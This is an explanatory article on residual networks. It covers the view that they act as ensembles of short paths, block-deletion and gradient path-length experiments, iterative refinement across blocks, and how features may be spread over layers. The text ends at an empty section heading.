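# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths and the gradual construction of features across layers

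## Residual blocks, paths and features: the background

A residual network is a deep neural network in which each unit adds something to its input instead of replacing it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for image classifiers, and transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use it. Because each unit only adds to its input, some researchers have proposed that such a network behaves more like a large collection of short chains of computation than like one long chain. The proposal matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because researchers in that field want to know whether a single layer computes a given concept or several layers compute it together.

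### From a plain layer to a residual block

A neural network passes a vector (a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that an input produces inside the network are called activations. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This algorithm calculates how the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

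In a plain network, each layer computes y = F(x). Three layers give y = F₃(F₂(F₁(x))), so the third layer receives information about the original input only through the second layer's output. A residual block computes y = x + F(x). The function F, usually two or three layers deep, is the block's branch, and the route that carries x forward unchanged is its skip connection. If the branch outputs zero, the block's output equals its input.

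He and colleagues added skip connections because plain networks trained poorly when they were very deep. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a plain network of 56 layers ended with a higher error than one of 20 layers, even on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. The deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its 20 trained layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find this solution or anything as good. Skip connections make it easy to reach, since a block only has to push the output of its branch towards zero to pass its input through nearly unchanged.

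The effect was clear on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photograph. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%. With skip connections, which added no weights, the same change lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%. The reason for the plain networks' failure was less clear. He and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be vanishing gradients, the tendency of the training signal to shrink as it travels back through many layers, because they had normalised the activations and found gradients of healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly. They also noticed that the layers in their residual networks produced smaller outputs than those in plain ones, and that these outputs shrank further as the network grew deeper, so each block changed the signal less.

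### The running sum

A second paper from the same group drew out what follows from stacking such blocks. If x₀ is the input to the first block and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of three blocks in turn, then

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₂).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* that a residual network's output is a sum, whereas a plain network, ignoring its nonlinear functions, gives a product of matrices. The gradient that reaches an early block is also a sum, with one term that has passed through no weights and others that have come through the later branches.

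This depends on the skip connection passing its input through unchanged. The 2015 design applied a ReLU after each addition, and the 2016 paper moved it into the branch so that the sum would be exact. When the researchers halved the outputs of both the skip connection and the branch in a 110-layer network, its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. Replacing each skip connection with a small trainable layer gave a similar error, 12.22%, although that layer could have learned to copy its input.

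Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones, because each branch's input includes the outputs of all earlier branches. For two blocks, the output is x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)). A signal can therefore go through both branches, through either one alone, or through only the skip connections. A path is a choice of branch or skip connection at every block in the network, and its length is the number of branches it goes through. Each additional block doubles the number of paths.

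An image classifier is better described as a few running sums joined end to end than as a single sum, because the network shrinks the image as it goes. It typically halves the image's height and width and doubles the number of channels, the values stored at each position. *FishNet* (2019), a paper on network design for vision, calls a stack of blocks that share one resolution a stage. Between stages the shapes no longer match, so x cannot be added directly to F(x). Networks usually handle this with a trainable projection on the skip connection, which turns the block into y = F(x) + Wx. He and colleagues concede that their sum does not strictly hold at these downsampling blocks, but they expect little harm because there are only two in their CIFAR networks and three in their ImageNet networks.

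A transformer has no such breaks. It divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and updates these vectors through a series of layers of the same width. A typical layer has two branches. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Each branch takes its input from a running sum, kept at every position, of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. It then adds its own output to that sum, so a transformer layer contains two residual blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Whatever a branch adds stays in the stream unless a later branch cancels it by adding its negative, and the researchers saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

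The stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without firmly committing to any. They and most others in the field assume that a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

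A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions overlap. Representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, in which three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, passed through a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exact.

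If two features are present at strength 1, the reading shows the right two, but each at strength ½. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, as if no feature were present. The scheme therefore works well only when features are rare. Suppose each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, and the other 99% avoid these errors.

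By definition, superposition requires feature directions to overlap. If two features are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the two neurons still represent only two features, so Shi and colleagues exclude this case. A feature that involves many neurons need not be in superposition, and a similar caution applies to features that appear in many layers.

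### Four ways for a feature to be present in many layers

Suppose the residual stream contains a number x, and the feature of interest is its absolute value, abs(x). A network can compute this with two neurons, since abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose also that after layer 6 the stream contains abs(x) along some direction and keeps it through the final layer. The network could have reached this state in at least four ways.

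| History of the feature | Layer 5 adds | Layer 6 adds | What remains without layer 5 | What remains without layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | abs(x) | nothing | nothing | abs(x) |
| Amplified | ½ abs(x) | ½ abs(x), copied from layer 5's result | nothing | ½ abs(x) |
| Computed in full by each layer | ½ abs(x), worked out from x | ½ abs(x), worked out from x | ½ abs(x) | ½ abs(x) |
| Computed jointly | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | correct for negative x, zero for positive x | correct for positive x, zero for negative x |

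A persistent feature has one origin, and the skip connections carry it to later layers. An amplified feature also has one origin, but later layers detect it in the residual stream and strengthen it. In other cases, several layers each compute the full feature from the same information, and their results differ only in their errors. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, call the general pattern ensemble averaging. Similar layers contribute the same estimate on average, but their errors differ and partly cancel. If k layers make independent errors of equal variance, averaging their estimates divides the error variance by k.

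A feature is in cross-layer superposition only if layers compute it jointly. Neither layer 5 nor layer 6 computes abs(x) alone, and someone who studied just one of them would find half the feature, mixed with whatever else the same neurons help represent. Whether a case qualifies depends on what one accepts as a feature. A researcher who counts "the positive part of x" as a feature could assign it to layer 5 and say that no feature is spread across layers.

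The stream looks the same in all four rows after layer 6. The amplified feature and the one that each layer computes in full also match after layer 5, so we can distinguish them only by removing layer 5. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty with real models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Their crosscoder is a dictionary of features fitted to several layers at once, and many of its features seemed to form gradually over depth. They wrote that this is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but that a feature produced at one layer and amplified at the next would look the same.

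The dictionaries can also overstate how widely features are spread across layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. Judged by its weights, the average dictionary entry was spread almost evenly over the eight layers, but blanking out one layer's input at a time showed that the entry's activation depended on only about two.

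### From short paths to spread features

The argument under examination connects the structure of residual networks to this last kind of feature. It has three steps.

1. Residual networks work mainly through many short paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed this after finding that short paths carry most of the gradient in training.
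2. Gradient descent therefore has little reason to place a feature in one particular block. If two neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same sum and add to the same sum, a neuron lowers the loss about equally well in either, a view that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, also hold about layers in large language models.
3. Features in deep transformers will therefore be spread over layers.

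Each step can fail separately. Veit and colleagues studied image classifiers, and language models might still rely on long chains of blocks. Even if they do not, short paths show only that a feature needs few branches, not that any branch could produce it. Two blocks are interchangeable only if the residual stream contains what is needed to build the feature at both points. A feature built from another feature has to come after it.

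The third step has a gap even if the second is sound. If nothing favors one block over another, a feature could still sit wholly within a single block, perhaps block 12 in one training run and block 13 in the next. And if features do spread, the ensemble view fits the third row of the table better than the fourth, because each member of an ensemble produces a complete answer. A transformer that worked this way could have the same feature in a dozen layers without any cross-layer superposition.

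## The view that a residual network is an ensemble of short paths

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. It tends to make fewer errors than its members do alone, and removing one member does little harm. Veit and colleagues proposed that a residual network behaves like an ensemble whose members are its paths. Besides measuring gradients, they removed or rearranged some blocks in trained networks and found that the networks kept working.

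### Counting the paths

In the running sum for three blocks, writing out the intermediate outputs x₁ and x₂ in full gives

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))).

F₁ now appears four times, F₂ twice and F₃ once, although all copies of a branch share the same weights. Veit and colleagues drew this expression as a tree and called it the unraveled view. Each path through the tree has a binary code with one digit per block, which is 1 if the path goes through the branch and 0 if it takes the skip connection. Path 101, for example, goes through the first and third branches and skips the second. Three blocks give eight codes: 000, three with a single 1, three with two 1s, and 111.

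With n blocks there are 2ⁿ codes, and so 2ⁿ paths. The number of paths of length k is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses, and most are close to n/2. The network that Veit and colleagues studied most closely had 54 blocks, which makes about 18 quadrillion paths. Their average length is 27, over 95% of them go through between 19 and 35 branches, and only one goes through all 54.

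A plain network has a single path through its layers, because it has no skip connections. One can also trace paths through its individual neurons, but they all have the same length. Residual networks have paths of many lengths.

Some researchers measure a network's depth by its average path length. *The Effective Depth Paradox*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, gives a 34-layer residual network an effective depth of 18.0, slightly below the 19.0 of a plain 19-layer network. This average weights every path equally. Veit and colleagues used "effective paths" more narrowly, for paths of the lengths that carry most of the gradient. They found these paths to be much shorter than average.

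Because the branches are nonlinear, redrawing the network in its unraveled form does not by itself make the output a plain sum of 2ⁿ separate terms. However, *On residual network depth* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the implied ensemble.

### Deleting blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-layer network with 66 blocks on ImageNet, using the standard procedure. They then removed the branch of one block at a time, which changes y = x + F(x) to y = x, and measured the error without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, an older plain network, on CIFAR-10, with 128 channels in every layer so that the remaining layers would still fit together after one was removed.

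Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the CIFAR-10 residual network, most deletions had no noticeable effect, but deleting a downsampling block raised the error modestly. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, though deleting its downsampling blocks raised the error more.

The unraveled view's explanation is that deleting a VGG layer breaks the only path, whereas deleting a residual branch removes only the half of the paths that go through it.

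The researchers next deleted several random blocks at once. The CIFAR-10 network's error increased smoothly with the number of deletions, reaching around 20% with ten blocks gone, and performance fell severely with 20 gone. The same type of network had an error of 6.10% when complete, so deleting ten blocks more than tripled the error, though Veit and colleagues describe the loss up to that point as slight.

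Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths. The paper gives this as a factor of roughly 10⁻⁶, but 2⁴⁴/2⁵⁴ is 1/1,024, or about one in a thousand. In any case, the total is a poor guide to the damage, because deletions remove long paths much more often than short ones. A path of length x survives only if none of its x branches is among the d deleted ones. The fraction that survives is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

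For a network of 54 blocks, the formula gives the following values.

| Path length | Left after 1 deletion | Left after 10 deletions | Left after 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.035% | about 3 in a billion |

Ten deletions leave about a tenth of the paths of length 10, but only about one in 2,800 of the paths of average length. The network is damaged but still works at that point, which fits better with dependence on the shorter paths. Ten deletions should have ruined it if it depended mainly on paths of average length. The severe loss after 20 deletions also fits, because almost all paths of length 10 are gone by then.

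Veit and colleagues took the smooth rise in error as a sign of an ensemble, because an ensemble's performance also changes gradually with the number of members. But other systems decline gradually too. If each block in a network handled a different unusual detail that matters for a few images, such as antlers or a ship's mast, every deletion would raise the error a little, even though no block duplicates another's work. The main rival explanation of these results is that each block makes a small correction to a shared estimate, which would also cause the network to fail gradually.

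Whether blocks specialise is still under study. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) starts from the path view and examines whether branches and their interactions act as sparse "experts" that matter only for some inputs. An average over a test set could hide such specialisation, since most images would not need the removed block.

The comparison with an ensemble is also loose because removing a residual branch changes the input to every later branch, so the remaining paths no longer compute quite what they did before. In an ordinary ensemble, the other models are unchanged when one is removed. Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

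### Shuffling blocks

In another test, the researchers kept all the blocks but swapped randomly chosen pairs. They measured the disorder with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the original order and falls as more pairs of blocks are reversed. The error again rose smoothly as the disorder increased.

The shuffling results are harder to reconcile with a strict hierarchy than the deletion results. Shuffling creates paths that never existed during training and puts some later transformations before earlier ones. If each block needed exactly the output of the block before it, a single swap should have greatly harmed performance.

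However, the researchers swapped only blocks with compatible dimensions and left the downsampling blocks in place. The three stages of such a network have different numbers of channels, so a block could move only within its own stage. The experiment therefore suggests that blocks within a stage are partly interchangeable. It does not show that the network would still work if a block from the first stage, which processes a detailed image with few channels, were swapped with one from the last. The error rose when blocks were swapped, so order mattered to some extent even within a stage.

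### Measuring the gradient along each path

The argument about short paths depends on the gradient. Near any given input, a branch acts approximately like a matrix, called its Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the branch's input alter its output. A skip connection contributes the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged. For two blocks with Jacobians J₁ and J₂, the combined effect is

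(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

The four terms correspond to the four paths. With n blocks, the product expands into 2ⁿ terms, as *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) sets out. This expansion is exact, so the gradient is a sum over paths even if the network's output is not. If each Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at most p, where p < 1, a term with k Jacobians multiplies it by at most pᵏ, so each long path contributes little to the gradient.

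Veit and colleagues measured this shrinkage in a trained 54-block network. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network. In the backward pass, they chose k blocks at random and passed the gradient only through the residual branches of those blocks and only through the skip connections of the others. They then recorded the size of the gradient at the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each path length k.

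The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with path length. The researchers estimated each length's total contribution by multiplying the average size by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which are 10 to 34 layers deep because each branch has two layers. These paths make up only 0.45% of all paths. Longer paths are much more numerous, but the gradient through each one is too small for them to contribute much.

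A simple model reproduces this range. If every branch multiplies the gradient's size by p, paths of length k contribute C(n, k)pᵏ in total. The average length, weighted by contribution, is then

n × p / (1 + p).

With 54 blocks and p = 0.26, this average is 11, and paths of length 5 to 17 account for about 97% of the total. With p = 1, the average would be 27. So the measured range is what we would expect if a typical branch passes on about a quarter of the gradient.

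Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the measurement on other networks. Long paths again carried much smaller gradients than short ones in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and in 101- and 152-layer networks trained on ImageNet. But gradients from different path lengths were more alike in their own wider network, which had only 17 blocks. Whether short paths dominate therefore depends on more of the network's design than its skip connections.

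Multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths assumes that all the gradients point the same way, because the sizes of vectors add up only in that case. Two paths with equal and opposite gradients contribute nothing together, yet the estimate counts both in full. If the directions were unrelated, the squares of the sizes would add up instead, and the average path length in the simple model with p = 0.26 would drop from 11 to about 3. This drop shows how much the answer depends on the assumption, but 3 is not a better estimate, because paths that share many branches are unlikely to have unrelated directions. Long paths could also matter more than the published range suggests, if short paths largely cancelled one another and long ones did not.

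*The exploding gradient problem demystified* uses a similar sum to estimate depth, and acknowledges that this treats all the terms as pointing in the same direction. Its estimates for residual networks are much higher than those of Veit and colleagues because it counts contributions down to a threshold of 10⁻⁶. The "effective" length therefore depends on how one adds the paths and which threshold one chooses.

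A short gradient path also differs from a shallow network working alone. Veit and colleagues ran each batch forward through all the blocks, so they calculated every Jacobian at activations that all the earlier blocks had helped produce. This means that a gradient that passes through only five branches can still depend on what fifty branches computed.

### Training with some of the blocks missing

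Veit and colleagues also tested whether training needs the long paths. They trained a 54-block network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. With 23 blocks, the paths have an average length of 11.5, close to the middle of the effective range. The network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all its blocks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

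They concluded that training needs only the effective paths. The experiment supports the somewhat weaker claim that blocks can learn useful functions without a fixed set of partners, and that the gradient never has to travel through more than 23 branches. During training, every image passed through 23 branches in sequence, so each batch included a path of length 23 and many others longer than 17. At test time the network used all 54 blocks, which restored the long paths, so the result does not show that the finished network would classify images as well if it could use only paths of length 5 to 17.

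The procedure is a variant of stochastic depth, a training method that Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*. Their method also drops random branches for each batch, but drops later ones more often. The first block is almost always active, and the last is active half the time. On average, about 40 of 54 blocks are active. At test time all blocks are active, and the network multiplies each branch's output by the probability that the branch was active in training.

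On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25% and cut training time by about a quarter. Increasing the depth to 1,202 layers raised the error to 6.67% with ordinary training but lowered it to 4.91% with stochastic depth. On ImageNet, the method brought no gain, as a 152-layer network trained equally long had an error of 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it. Huang and colleagues suggested that the method might help on ImageNet only with larger models.

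They gave two explanations for the improvement. The first is that shorter networks pass stronger gradients to their early layers. The second is that training many random subnetworks with shared weights resembles training an ensemble, in which case the complete network at test time approximates an average of all 2ⁿ subnetworks.

This alone would be weak evidence about networks with ordinary training, since stochastic depth trains blocks to work when others are missing. Veit and colleagues therefore repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained this way. It was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, so ordinary training had already produced most of the tolerance to deletion. The small improvement came mainly from the downsampling blocks, whose removal did less damage than in the ordinary network.

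### Why short paths dominate

Veit and colleagues did not explain why the branches weaken the gradient so much. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) traced the effect to batch normalisation, which rescales activations so that each channel has mean zero and variance one across a batch of inputs.

Residual networks usually apply normalisation inside the branch. At the start of training, each branch therefore adds an output with a variance of about 1 to the running sum. The variance of the sum grows by about 1 per block, so the sum that enters block ℓ has a variance of about ℓ. The branch contributes only about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of that block's output, which is 1/2 at the first block and 1/51 at the fiftieth. The gradient passing back through the branch also shrinks with depth, because normalisation divides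 the branch's input by about √ℓ.

To test this explanation, De and Smith removed batch normalisation and multiplied each branch by an adjustable number α. When α started at 1, a 16-layer network trained well on CIFAR-10, but a 100-layer one did not train. When α started at 1/√d, where d is the number of blocks, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers reached 94.2% accuracy, close to the 94.6% of a 1,000-layer network with batch normalisation.

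De and Smith also tried dividing each block's entire output by √2. This stops the activations from growing but leaves the branch as strong as the skip connection. A 100-layer network then reached only 88.9%, and a 1,000-layer network failed to train. So very deep networks seem to need branches that are weak relative to their skip connections, at least initially. De and Smith argue that the same reasoning applies to transformers that normalise inside each branch.

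The balance between short and long paths can shift during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) analysed a simplified residual network with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. In their model, the number β combines the scale of the weights, the network's width and the chance that a ReLU is active. In very deep networks, the dominant path length as a fraction of total depth approaches β/(1 + β), the same form as in the simple model above. With a common choice of starting weights, the dominant length is less than half the depth, and batch normalisation shortens it further.

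Littwin and Wolf then argued that training increases the scale of the branches, which shifts the emphasis to longer paths. They observed this increase in scale in a 10-layer network that learned to separate artificial clusters of data. Their theory relies on assumptions they acknowledge are false, such as independence between the inputs to different paths, so it suggests the direction of the change but does not reliably predict its size in real networks. If path lengths do grow during training, gradients earlier in training came through even shorter paths than those Veit and colleagues measured in a trained network.

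Veit and colleagues argue that deep residual networks are trainable because short paths let them avoid vanishing gradients, and that the networks do not preserve the gradient through their full depth. Zaeemzadeh, Rahnavard and Shah (2018) objected in *Norm-Preservation* that each block does preserve the gradient's size. They proved that, for a class of smooth and invertible target functions, a residual network can represent the function with blocks that barely change the gradient's size, and that the change per block gets smaller as the network gets deeper.

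Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agreed. During the first 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, the gradient had nearly the same size on both sides of each block with an identity skip connection. The sizes matched more closely in the 83- and 164-layer networks than in the 20-layer one. Only the three blocks that change the signal's dimensions showed a clear difference. A plain 164-layer network became unstable and stopped training after ten epochs.

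The two descriptions are compatible. If a branch's Jacobian is small, I + J is close to I, so the block passes on the total gradient almost unchanged. For the same reason, a term that multiplies many Jacobians together is tiny. The total gradient survives the full depth of the network because most of it passes through skip connections. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues rule out the idea that the gradient as a whole fades with depth and reaches the early blocks only through a few shortcuts.

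Short effective paths may not be unique to residual networks. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* splits each layer of a plain network into its function before training and the change made by training. The same expansion applies, with the initial functions in place of the skip connections. If the changes are small, few terms matter, and the network is effectively shallow in the same sense.

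The paper tests this on plain networks with 51 linear layers by replacing many of the lower layers with linear approximations. Two of the four designs lost little accuracy even when this greatly reduced their depth. All four had high errors by the standards of the time, so their effective shallowness was a symptom of poor training. A network can have few layers that depend closely on one another because it works well without long chains of them, or because training failed to build those chains.

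### Building shallow networks on purpose

If short paths do most of the work, a network that has no long paths should perform about as well. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tried this by giving each block several branches side by side. A block with k branches computes

y = x + F¹(x) + F²(x) + … + Fᵏ(x).

A 14-layer network with ten branches in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. It had about 1.7 million weights, the same number as a 110-layer residual network, whose published errors were 6.61% for the original 2015 design and 6.37% for the 2016 version. The 14-layer network has only six blocks in sequence, so no path can go through more than six branches.

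The match is less close when the same laboratory trained both networks. In Abdi and Nahavandi's own training runs, the 110-layer network had a median error of 6.02%, 0.4 percentage points lower than the 14-layer network's. An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block, whose paths therefore pass through at most three branches, did clearly worse, at 7.37%.

They also compared three pairs of networks with equal numbers of weights, training each network five times.

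| Weights | Deep network | Median error | Shallower network with four branches per block | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

Adding depth helped up to about 20 layers on this dataset. Beyond that, adding parallel branches worked at least as well as adding blocks. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, but the threshold was higher. With two branches per block, an 18-layer network did worse than an ordinary 34-layer network (27.39% error against 26.73%), while a 101-layer network did slightly better than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53% against 21.66%).

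Abdi and Nahavandi read these results as support for an ensemble with exponentially many members. Their figures better support the idea that short paths matter than the idea that having many paths matters. They count 2⁶⁰ paths in the 14-layer network because they treat every subset of its 60 branches as a path. But a term in the gradient's expansion goes through at most one branch per block. Each of the six blocks has ten branches and a skip connection, so there are 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. The 110-layer network has about ten billion times as many, yet its error is only slightly lower. The number of paths in a deep residual network therefore cannot be the main source of its accuracy.

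Because the effective paths in the 110-layer network had at most 17 branches, Wu and colleagues limited their best network to 17 blocks and made it much wider. Its error on ImageNet was 19.2%, compared with 20.7% for a 200-layer residual network. The comparison shows that 200 layers were not necessary for that accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, because width gives each block more capacity.

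They did not conclude that depth is unnecessary. Another of their networks, with only eight blocks, had a lower ImageNet error than a 101-layer residual network (21.0% against 22.1%). But when they adapted both to label every pixel of an image by the object it belongs to, the 101-layer network scored higher on a measure of overlap with the correct regions (75.4% against 73.4%). Classification error alone can therefore understate what the additional blocks contribute.

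## The view that successive blocks refine the same features

In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that most blocks refine existing features instead of computing new ones. Within a stage, the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and each later block improves it. New features appear only between stages, where a projection changes the signal's dimensions. They called this unrolled iterative estimation, and others call it iterative refinement. They proposed it to address a problem that the ensemble view leaves open. If every block turned its input into a new set of features, deleting one would give the next block an input it had not been trained to use, and paths of different lengths could not work together.

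### One estimate, improved block by block

Let A be the value towards which a feature is converging for a given image, and let aₖ be its value after block k. Greff and colleagues assume that each block's estimate is right on average over all images:

E[aₖ − A] = 0.

Single estimates may be far off, as long as the errors balance out. The same holds for the previous block, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

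E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0.

The new estimate is the old one plus a change, aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + F. This is the formula for a residual block, with the added condition that F averages zero over the data.

The derivation establishes less than it seems to, because one can write any new value as the old value plus a change. The assumption adds only that the change averages zero. A block could meet that condition without refining anything, for example by replacing a feature with an unrelated one that has the same average. Greff and colleagues point out that batch normalisation also tends to keep the average of F near zero.

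To test the assumption, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a trained 50-layer residual network and compared the blocks within each of its four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero. In the fourth, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage, which they took as a sign of refinement. This is weak evidence because the true A is unknown, and the obvious substitute is the stage's final output. A running sum usually gets closer to its own final value as fewer terms remain, even when the terms are unrelated.

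A visualisation reproduced from other researchers gives more direct evidence. It follows one filter through the three blocks of a stage. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six specular highlights, the bright reflections on shiny surfaces. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter kept its role but became more selective.

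Refinement offers a simple explanation for the deletion experiments. When one block is deleted, the next block receives a worse estimate of the same features, but it can still refine them in much the same way. Blocks within a stage have the same kind of input and output, which would explain why Veit and colleagues could swap them with limited damage. Deleting a downsampling block does more harm because that block replaces one set of features with another. Greff and colleagues accept that a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements, so they expect shuffling to do moderate damage.

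They apply the same reasoning to highway networks, a slightly older design in which a trainable gate T mixes the input x with a new estimate H:

y = (1 − T)x + TH.

If the errors of x and H are independent, the best mixture gives more weight to whichever has the smaller error variance. If every block supplies a new estimate of equal quality, the second estimate should get a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and the fourth 1/4, which produces a running average of all the estimates. Refinement then gives the same result as ensemble averaging. However, the branch adds T(H − x), so its output must depend on the current estimate, whereas a member of an ordinary ensemble computes its output without using the others.

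An experiment by Greff and colleagues also shows a limit of refinement. Replacing the highway layers in a small language model with residual layers raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 79.1 to 91.3. With a plain layer, it was 92.6. They suggest that the task requires the network to replace some features outright, which is easier with a gate than with a fixed skip connection.

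### Blocks as steps down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement in a way that does not involve the unknown A. Let h be the activations that enter a block, and let L(h) be the loss if the final classifier read h directly. If the branch's output F(h) is small, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h.

The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If F(h) points more than 90 degrees away from it, the dot product is negative and the block lowers the loss. Applying the formula to one block after another gives a final loss that is roughly the loss at an early block plus one dot product for each later block. Training reduces this total, so it favours branches whose outputs point against the gradient. Each block then acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent, but on the activations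 for one image rather than on the weights. The formula omits terms that grow with the square of F, so it is accurate only for blocks that change the activations slightly.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each branch's output and the gradient. A cosine of −1 means the two point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles. They used four kinds of residual network, including the 110-layer one, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The average cosine was negative for every block and generally more negative in later blocks. For the last block of the 110-layer network, it was about −0.1.

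That value is small but well beyond chance. The activations in the last stage consist of 4,096 numbers (64 channels at 8 × 8 positions), and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But a cosine of −0.1 means that only 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient, so most of what the block adds has no first-order effect on the loss for that image.

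A negative cosine is also consistent with explanations other than refinement. Any small change that lowers the loss has a negative dot product with the gradient, whether the block sharpened an existing feature, added a new one that the classifier can use, or contributed another prediction to an ensemble. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves note the resemblance to gradient boosting, which builds an ensemble by fitting each new model to the errors left by the previous ones.

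### Early blocks and late blocks

They also compared the size of each branch's output with the size of its input, which helps show which blocks refine. In two of their networks that had no trainable projections between blocks, the first few blocks changed the activations greatly, adding outputs up to twice as large as their input, while later blocks changed them little. One of these networks kept a single resolution throughout its 10 blocks, and the other had 30 blocks with simple averaging between stages. Deleting the first few blocks was catastrophic, but deleting most of the later ones had minimal effect.

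The contrast was milder in the 110-layer network and in a wide 12-block network, both of which have trainable projections between stages. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that these projections compute most of the new features, and that early blocks do this in networks without projections. The remaining blocks mostly refine existing features. The tolerance to deletion that Veit and colleagues found therefore does not extend to every block in every residual network.

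To test what the late blocks do, the researchers attached the classifier after each block of the last stage. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, overall accuracy barely changed, and the improvement was concentrated in borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would change whether the prediction was right. The next block corrected many of these, but results became somewhat worse for images that the network already classified correctly. On test images, the final block raised the average loss.

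### Running the same block repeatedly

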